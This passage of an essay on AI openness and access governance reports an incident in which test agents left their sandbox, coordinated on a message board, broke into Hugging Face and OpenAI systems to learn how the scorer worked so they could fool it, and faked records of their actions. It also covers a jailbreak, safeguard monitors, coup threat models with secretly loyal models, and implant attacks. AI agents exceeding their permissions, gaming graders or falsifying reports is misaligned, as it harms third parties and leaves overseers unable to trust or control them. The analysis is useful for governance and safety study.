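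Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. They were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but some found ways to leave messages for each other in a shared internal service and reach outside systems.

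OpenAI invited two organisations that study risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others. In many cases, an agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its task and took part anyway.

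Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. RAND's security levels mostly describe attackers trying to get in, but this attacker was a product under test that was already inside OpenAI.

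### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face and in public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident, and later rebuild the affected service and resume testing | |
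| 11–13 July | Agents carry out the main attack | Hugging Face detects the intruders and shuts them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces an attack by unknown AI agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer concerned about its own data | |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to the agents and then to the attack | |
| 21 July | | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
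| 26 August | | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, at the end of this sequence, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had used and, oddly, learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI told the public within about a day of finding out, but about eight weeks had passed between the first observation in May and the admission in July. The people handling the July security incident did not know what the other team had seen, and OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner. This was mostly a failure to notice and pass on information rather than an attempt to hide it, but it left Hugging Face as unprepared as concealment would have.

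The incident supports openness about accidents much more than openness about model weights. Publishing the May observation might have helped, because other companies would have known to look for agents escaping from tests, and outsiders might have asked why the tests continued. Publishing the weights would not have helped, and it would have let anyone run the agents that carried out the attack.

In another case, OpenAI learned of an intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, before the portal's operators did, and told the Australian government only after a delay. This kind of secrecy is more troubling because operators can't replace stolen passwords or warn users about an intrusion they haven't heard of, while the company that caused or discovered it may prefer to finish its own investigation first. A deadline for telling victims would protect them without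 requiring the company to publish anything.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI initially said on 21 July that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not make this check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

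This correction matters for prevention because, if the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by hiding the answers better. Agents that try to fool whatever judges them are a more general problem, one that also affects investigators. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

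OpenAI's own report in August gave a similar account of the scorer. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omitted the exact instructions researchers had given the agents. She found Hugging Face's technical account, published four weeks earlier, more specific, with code and evidence from its systems.

### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

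Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruders had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first gave the records to leading closed models through their APIs. The records contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that blocked the requests.

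Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. Another reason to run the model itself was that the records contained stolen credentials, which it did not want to send to another company. It did not yet know who the attacker was, and using OpenAI's models would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

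Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advises defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an attack. This is sensible for organisations with the necessary computers and staff. Others could arrange special access to a closed model in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access afterwards, and had to do something similar for its own investigators because the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol initially interfered with their analysis too. Special access solves the problem of blocked requests, but defenders still have to send their evidence to the provider, which can refuse to grant access.

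The head of Hugging Face, Clem Delangue, drew the broader lesson that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. His company earns its money from open models, so he would probably have said this anyway. The episode does support the narrower claim that a defender was better off because a capable model existed that nobody could switch off or restrict.

### Auditing a company without publishing its models

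Companies can reply that outsiders don't need the weights if trusted inspectors can examine them in private. Some companies have moved towards this. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that outside experts work inside AI companies as embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that six companies had signed a White House accord that includes internal controls and an external auditor.

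If evaluators had been inside OpenAI in May, they might have connected that month's observation with the June alert. But the accord and the pledges are voluntary, so a company could drop them when an audit became embarrassing. Richard Acton saw the same weakness in promises to users who have no right to fork. Illinois has an audit law, and a company can't drop a legal duty so easily. Even a law leaves many questions open, including who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the result.

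Those details determined how much the August investigation could achieve. The investigation, which preceded Amodei's proposal, is better evidence than any of the pledges because the investigators described the terms they worked under. The Decoder summarises the access METR wants for a thorough investigation, which can be compared with the access it had.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
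|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

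The access was still substantial. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected, then almost everything relevant after they wrote in their draft that this was too few. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though agents running the same model had taken part in the attack.

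OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the investigation. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, so readers can't learn from the report whether another attack is likely.

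Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything serious. But even an honest auditor has a reason to be gentle when they need the company's permission to return.

Public authorities can investigate a company without its invitation. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Officials can subpoena material that a company would leave out of a voluntary audit, but they may lack the skill to interpret it. They could hire investigators like METR's and set the scope themselves.

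### Readers who trust neither the company nor the auditor

A confidential audit gives the public one more party to trust. That is enough for people who trust an auditor such as METR, and probably for many who don't know much about it. But it can't create common knowledge of security that includes people who think the auditor is too friendly with the company, or a Chinese hospital that suspects both the auditor and the company of serving the US government. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without trusting Z.ai, but no Chinese institute can do the same with GPT-6 Astra.

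Letting each side choose its own auditor would help. If the critic's auditor and the company's reach the same result, a sceptic has much less reason to doubt it. However, more people would see the secrets, and a company may reasonably refuse an auditor chosen by a foreign rival.

Arms control offers a way to verify something while revealing less about it. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists worked together on ways to check a nuclear warhead without letting inspectors see its design. They developed a device to measure the radiation from a closed container and show only a green or red light. Both sides could examine the device, so neither had to trust the other's equipment.

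An AI company could try something similar. The company and its critics would agree on a test, publish the testing software and run it on a computer that both sides had inspected. The computer would release only the score and a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Customers would still need a way to confirm that the service they use runs the model with that fingerprint.

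This could work for an implant's decoder. If a court only needs to know how often the decoder produces words the patient did not intend, a score on an agreed test might satisfy both sides. A test would have been much less useful in the July investigation, because nobody would have known beforehand to check whether agents on separate tasks could organise an attack together, and the investigators understood the motive only by reading what the agents had written. An inquiry like that needs people with wide access and the freedom to follow unexpected leads. Those who distrust these investigators can do little except ask for their own.

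## Who gets access, and who holds the capability

People who cannot inspect a closed model can still benefit from it, as long as its owner lets them use it. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule the owner's decision about who can use a model.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same system without some of those safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic meant Mythos 5 only for selected institutions.

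Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

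Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a certain program and fix its flaws. Anthropic says it had seen this method find a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave outsiders no details to check its account against.

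OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-5.6, when it agreed to limit the initial release. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the government asked the company to start with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI submitted the partners' names and officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

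| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdraws both models | |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for roughly 100 companies and federal agencies | OpenAI begins a preview for about 20 organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | |
| 9 July | | Planned public launch |

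The figures for 26 June come from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, which adds that OpenAI did not name its 20 organisations.

Officials and journalists disagree about whether OpenAI needed permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and a White House official who denied it. The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models and asked agencies to design a voluntary review. The official may be legally correct, but the government had just forced a competitor's best products off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

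### How structured access works

In a 2022 paper, AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described structured access as an alternative to publishing a model. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a service it controls, so it can decide who gets access, for what purposes, and for how long.

The arrangements for the strongest cyber models show how fine these distinctions have become. An ordinary customer of Fable 5 and a security team with Mythos 5 are using nearly the same system, but only the team gets full answers about breaking into software. OpenAI checks GPT-5.6 in several stages:

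- the model itself is trained to refuse prohibited requests;
- a separate program monitors each answer as the model writes it;
- if that program detects a possible violation, it can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation;
- repeated warnings can lead to a review of the customer's whole account.

Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Customers give up some privacy for this protection, which a hospital might reasonably refuse to do.

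Anthropic decides who gets its least restricted models through Project Glasswing, the programme it began in April with Mythos Preview. By June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the rollout to the US government was sometimes difficult, even for a cybersecurity agency that seemed an obvious candidate. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software, or a start-up that makes implants, is in a much weaker position than Apple to ask for access.

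### What rationing achieves

The main argument for rationing is that it gives defenders time. Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws before attackers could buy a similar model. In a joint report published in November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) cited an American AI developer that said in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees' foreword does not name the developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu. If the developer is right, rationing gave defenders about five months.

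The committees add that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe break-ins at large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy of the model, no company could have cut off access.

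Imperfect rationing can still be useful. Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find a jailbreak that works against most of Fable 5's safeguards. It aims to make such methods take substantial resources to develop and to detect their use quickly. Officials apparently applied a much stricter standard in June, and Anthropic argued that this standard would stop almost every new model from any company. I think Anthropic is right about that, because no company has built a useful model that nobody can jailbreak.

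### The power to cut people off

Gatekeepers can also exclude people for bad reasons, or by accident. Suppose a woman in Germany uses a speech implant whose software sends its rough output to Fable 5 to correct the wording. On 12 June she would have lost some of her ability to communicate because of her nationality and a minor flaw in a service she had never misused, and she would have had nobody to appeal to.

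This example is invented, but ordinary customers felt something similar. Haitham Mengad, whose company makes AI tools for music, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 made him realise how dependent he had become, and compared the model to a drug. The same article quotes other business people who now want to be able to switch between models, including open ones.

The lack of rules makes this power more worrying. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the June measures a "backdoor licensing regime", according to Roytburg and Nolan. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, complained that the informal system had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would benefit from clearer limits. Without published criteria, a company can't tell whether officials have refused it because of a danger or a quarrel. Anthropic was already in a dispute with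 the Pentagon over military use of its models when the order arrived. There is no evidence that the dispute caused the order, but written reasons would have made this easier to check.

Anthropic doesn't object to the government having such a power, but it wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. After the controls ended, the company promised to let federal authorities test its strongest models before release, according to Fortune (2026). It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. An agreed score would make it harder to ban a model over a trivial flaw, but the same few companies would help write the standard for everyone else.

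### AI-enabled coups

The most extreme form of this worry is that someone could use AI to seize a country. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that nobody can seize or hold a state alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, the dictator needs far fewer people to cooperate.

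The authors identify three dangers. Publishing a model's weights would help with them to very different degrees.

| Danger | How it could help a coup | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI systems replace soldiers or officials and obey one leader, even against the law | Little, because the leader could retrain a downloaded model to obey |
| Secret loyalty | Somebody hides obedience to one person in a model that others then deploy | Outsiders could test the model, but might miss a well-hidden trigger |
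| Exclusive access | A small group has far better AI for strategy, weapons or hacking than everyone else | Potentially large, if other people have the computers to run it |

If a much stronger model arrived under today's access arrangements, the people who decide on access would have an enormous advantage. Current models can't replace an army, and the few hundred organisations with early access to a cyber model are not a conspiracy. Exclusive access is the hardest of the three dangers to notice, because a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it.

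Davidson and his colleagues mostly recommend remedies short of publication. They want developers to share powerful systems with several independent parties, let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and train models to refuse to help with a coup. They also want governments to require military AI to obey the law. This is structured access with control split among several parties. It works well if those parties are independent, for instance a parliament, a court and an allied government, and badly if one president appoints them all.

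### Bostrom's two effects of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this conflict in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished several things a developer can be open about, including its source code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expected openness to be mostly good in the short term, because it lets more people use a discovery without leaving less of it for others.

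For advanced AI, he saw openness as making it less likely that one small group will monopolise the technology. But openness also keeps competitors closer together, which may leave the leading developer unable to slow down for safety. If a safety measure takes three months, a company that is six months ahead can adopt it and remain in front, but a company with a two-month lead has to either skip it or lose the lead.

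Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had studied such a race with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In one case, two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's exceeds its rival's by Δ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so s is subtracted from its capability, and the team with the higher result wins.

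The rival values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by the leader at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so the attempt is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival therefore holds back if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

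The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.6 and total enmity (e = 1), it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If publication halves the lead to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. But if enmity also fell to 0.5, the leader could return to a safety level of 0.6. A treaty or cooperation agreement that reduces enmity can therefore make up for a smaller lead.

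"Racing to the Precipice" also found that more teams, and more knowledge of each other's capabilities, can increase the danger of an AI disaster. Bostrom still thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, though he was more doubtful about sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities. He said the answer depends partly on whose interests count, because people alive today gain more from fast progress, while future generations mainly need the technology not to end in disaster.

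His argument applies most strongly to a leader that publishes its best model, since publishing gives away its entire lead. None of the leading American companies does this. When Zhipu or Moonshot publishes a model several months behind, the leader's nearest competitor is usually still another closed company. Less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 was competitive with it on one cybersecurity benchmark. So secrecy hasn't given the leaders much room to slow down, and publication by followers probably reduces that room only a little. Publication would matter more if the closed companies agreed to slow down together, because the open developers could then catch up with all of them.

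### Whether open weights spread power

If openness spreads control, the rapid growth of open-weight models should have made users less dependent on any one supplier. The most often quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and they count the tokens each model handles.

| Period | What the figure counts | Share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
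| Late 2024 | Chinese open-weight models, all users | 1.2% |
| Late 2025 | Chinese open-weight models, all users | nearly 30% |
| April 2026 | Chinese developers, all users | over 45% |
| June 2026 | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI combined | 33%, down from 55% in January |
| July 2026 | Chinese models, US companies | about 60% |

The first two figures come from an OpenRouter study summarised in the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). The April figure comes from the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, and the June figure comes from Dawn. The July figure is from Bloomberg, as cited in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

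OpenRouter's token counts are a poor measure of the whole market. Developers who use OpenRouter like to compare models, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. On the other hand, nobody counts the tokens of a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers. For this reason, the House committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models (Uren, Lawfare, 2026).

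A model's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of spending. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. At that ratio, Chinese models with 60% of the tokens would receive less than 5% of the spending. Even if American models cost only five times as much, the Chinese share would be about 23%. The closed companies may therefore lose most of the traffic but keep most of the revenue that pays for the next generation of models.

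#### What users gain

The House committees asked three American companies why they use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version helps Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises around 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid the models' developers or has a contract with them.

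This transfers power to the user. Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's assistant, raise its price or read its customers' messages, and no export order could have removed it overnight as the June order removed Fable 5. Even the committees' chairmen acknowledged in July that such models offer an alternative to a small number of proprietary providers, in the letter to DoorDash that they released with the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Hugging Face benefited in the same way when closed models refused to help it investigate an attack.

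Open weights also let many companies compete to run the same model. The Manhattan Institute points out that this competition among cloud giants and specialist firms pushes prices towards the cost of the computing. A customer who dislikes one host can move to another without changing models.

#### Who supplies the next model

A downloaded model does not improve, and few users can afford to train a replacement. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. The House committees believe China is creating this dependence deliberately. They say that state funds help developers survive heavy losses, that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

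The change in licences is the strongest part of their evidence, because anyone can read the terms. Beijing's intentions are harder to establish. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a wide range of Chinese developers with different commercial strategies, which suggests competition more than a single plan. Competition also protects users by giving them alternatives. DoorDash, for example, has looked at models from at least six Chinese developers. But an order from Beijing could affect all Chinese developers at once, because they are subject to the same government.

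Meta, the main American example, shows that a developer can also change its mind about openness without government involvement. It published its Llama models for years. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta could afford to do this because selling access to AI wasn't its business model. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Dawn now describes the company as having stepped back from its earlier advocacy, although the Takshashila Institution still lists it with Google and Nvidia among American firms that offer open-weight models. Llama's licence protected people who already had the models, but it could not oblige Meta to publish a successor.

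Supply is fairly concentrated by country too. The Manhattan Institute reports Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the site and American models 36.5% over the year to February 2026, leaving less than a quarter for the rest of the world. Someone in Brazil or Kenya can choose from many more models than before, but most of them still come from China and the United States.

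#### What a maker leaves behind

The Manhattan Institute collects several tests of how a developer's choices persist in a model that others download. CAISI, the US testing centre, found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, even in English and on downloaded copies. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models and reported that three of them produced code with more security flaws if the prompt described the user as a US government employee.

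These results are worrying, but they don't show sabotage. Training a model to avoid political subjects could also make it behave erratically when one comes up. The Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state planted a backdoor. Outsiders could run these tests partly because the weights were public, and a user who knows about the problem can retrain the model or check its code. Uren finds the House committees vague on this point, since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. He notes that DoorDash already treats all output from its models as untrusted.

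#### Who owns the computers

A model's weights are useful only to people with access to chips that can run them. Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model that the American coding company Cursor used to build its own, has about a trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, more than 15 times the memory of a good home graphics card. A hospital could buy or rent enough hardware, but most individuals have to use somebody else's.

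The number of chips matters even more for the balance of power. Suppose each copy of a model needs eight chips. A government with 80,000 chips can run 10,000 copies at once, while a city with 80 chips can run ten. With the same model, the government effectively has a workforce a thousand times larger. Publishing the model would therefore reduce the danger of someone using exclusive access in a coup, but would not remove it.

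Governments can also restrict access to chips directly. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that in November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through foreign data centres. Open weights therefore let people use and adapt a model independently at its current level, but give much less independence to anyone who wants to run it on a large scale or build the next one.

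### The July letter and its signatories

The debate turned to lobbying in July, after Moonshot announced its powerful Kimi K3 and officials in Washington discussed restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* reports 25 original signatories, including technology companies, investors and foundations. The signatories argued that open weights let researchers everywhere examine models and fix weaknesses, and that restrictions would drive innovation abroad.

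OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

| Company | Public position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Posted the letter and launched an alliance for open AI security tools | Sells chips to anyone who runs or trains a model |
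| Dell | Signed | Sells the servers |
| Microsoft | Signed | Sells access to many companies' models through its cloud service |
| Google | Signed later | Sells closed models and cloud computing, and publishes the Gemma models |
| OpenAI | Signed later | Sells closed models that cheaper Chinese ones undercut |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models that cheaper Chinese ones undercut |

Almost everyone took the side that suits their business, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of who is right. OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. It signed a letter against restrictions while lobbying for some, which is odd, though it publishes some open-weight models and might sincerely support American ones while opposing Chinese ones.

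Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he isn't opposed to open-weight models, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed*. But he doubts that they make safeguards easier to develop, or that giving everyone a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The evidence on cyberattacks mostly supports his second doubt, because attackers can use a new model at once while defenders need time to install patches. His argument is weaker for an implant's decoder or a translation model, which are of very little use to an attacker.

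### Rules for models that anyone can download

In August the White House settled on a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. People familiar with it told CNN that it covers only the most powerful closed models and excludes open ones, at least for now. Because the review is voluntary, Chinese developers probably wouldn't submit their open models even if the framework covered them. For American developers, though, the exclusion seems backwards. Open models need review before release more than closed ones do, because nobody can recall an open model if reviewers miss something, whereas a company can still withdraw or restrict a closed one.

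The European Union's AI Act of 2024 normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act waives these duties for developers who publish the weights under a free and open source licence, though they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. The waiver doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

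That limit may miss capable models. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight for each token. The original Kimi K2 of 2025 used 32 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a third of the limit. European regulators can also designate a model below the limit, so the exemption is not automatic. The European Commission's guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict large users, which would probably exclude models released under the newer Chinese terms that the House committees describe. The maker of a high-risk system, such as the decoder in a medical implant, cannot avoid the Act's safety duties by publishing the code.

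The House committees want to restrict Chinese models and replace them with American ones. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists proposed bans in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The committees' other main proposal is a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and guaranteed government demand. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, adds that the committees want companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside their products.

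A bill of materials would be useful whichever country a model came from, because a company can't replace or test a model if it doesn't know where it is using it. The bans make sense for a water system or a military contractor, where a hidden fault could do great damage, but would be harder to justify for a company that summarises complaints on its own servers. Companies choose Chinese models because no American open model offers the same quality at the same price, and the national programme deals with that problem. It would also let its developers train on the output of closed American models, as some Chinese developers allegedly did without permission. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to strongly resist that.

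Those companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, each company should have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. Users would then know that another American model was coming, which would solve much of the problem that Meta's change of mind created.

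The institute admits that the range of suitable capability is narrow. A published model must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough that nobody regrets its release, and different enough from the company's best product to protect the company's secrets. Evaluators might find no such model in a given year, particularly in cybersecurity. The exchange would also allow the most powerful AI companies to coordinate, which could strengthen their control over the best models even as older ones became public. In the race model, the exchange would make caution easier by reducing enmity between the leaders, but harder by bringing their followers closer. A government that adopted the plan should therefore let evaluators delay a scheduled release.

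## Security and control of brain implants

A criminal gains little from a copy of an implant's decoder, so the main reason for withholding a powerful AI model hardly applies to decoders. The danger is that someone will interfere with the implant inside a patient's head. Public code makes some kinds of interference harder, but it doesn't help a person who never wanted the implant.

### From the electrodes to the loudspeaker and back

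When a woman who has lost her speech asks for water through an implant, signals from her brain pass from the electrodes through the firmware and over a radio link to a computer beside her. A decoder on the computer turns the signals into text, and an application reads the text aloud. A stimulating implant also receives commands. A doctor's tablet sends it settings over the radio link, and the firmware controls the timing and strength of the electrodes' pulses.

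| Part | What an attacker could read | What an attacker could alter | What the patient loses if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Little without surgery | The signal, by changing what the patient sees or hears | All signals from that area |
| Firmware | Raw signals and settings | What the implant records, sends or accepts | The whole implant, perhaps until surgery |
| Radio link | Recordings and commands on their way | Commands and settings | Contact with the computer |
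| Decoder | Intended words and movements | Which words or movements come out | Speech, or control of the cursor |
| Application | Messages and passwords | Where messages go, or what a robotic glove does | One function, usually briefly |
| Stimulation | Details of the treatment | The strength and timing of pulses | Relief from symptoms |

The firmware needs the most protection, because whoever controls it controls everything the later steps receive. It is also the hardest part to restore. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu et al., 2025) points out that doctors can easily reset most medical devices or reach them from outside the body, but that a disabled BCI may require surgery.

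The application is probably the easiest target, since it runs on an ordinary phone or computer with the usual weaknesses. A thief who infects that device can read every message the woman dictates without needing access to the implant. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2019) described a trend towards connecting BCIs to the internet and even to other brains, which would give remote attackers more ways in.

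### Demonstrated attacks and conjecture

Schroder's team, most of them at Yale, sorted the threats by how close an attacker has to be. Some attackers would have to touch the device, others would need a phone paired with it or access to the same local network, and a few could connect from anywhere in the world. The team modeled an average person with a wireless implant, who would mostly attract opportunists with little skill. A politician with the same implant should expect much more skilled attackers.

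The paper gives no numerical probabilities, and it discusses both attacks that researchers have carried out and attacks that nobody has. The table separates the two and also includes a 2018 study in which Eduard Marin and colleagues examined a neurostimulator, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the nervous system.

| Attack | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Hijacking an insulin pump by radio | Researchers did this in 2011 |
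| Putting malicious software on a pacemaker | Researchers did this in 2018 |
| Sending false commands to a neurostimulator | Marin and colleagues did this in a laboratory |
| Misleading a BCI by altering what its user sees or hears | Researchers have shown this in experiments |
| Making a patient move against their will | No known demonstration through a hacked BCI |
| Spreading from one implant to another in the same body | A suggestion from 2016 |
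| Manipulating millions of users at once | Conjecture, since only a few hundred people have an implanted BCI |

Marin's study is the most useful for the dispute over openness. The manufacturer had kept the neurostimulator's radio protocol secret, but the researchers worked it out with inexpensive equipment. They found that the device did not encrypt messages or check who had sent them. Its only protection was the secrecy of its design, which Kerckhoffs had warned armies not to rely on.

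Schroder and colleagues also imagine a mass attack that paralyses infrastructure by incapacitating the people who run it. This is a fair reason to secure implants before they become common, but it doesn't help much in judging the danger to today's patients. The paper overstates how unusual BCIs are by classing malicious software updates as a risk unique to them. The pacemaker attack it cites shows that other implants can run malicious software too.

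### Whether a hacked implant could take away motor control

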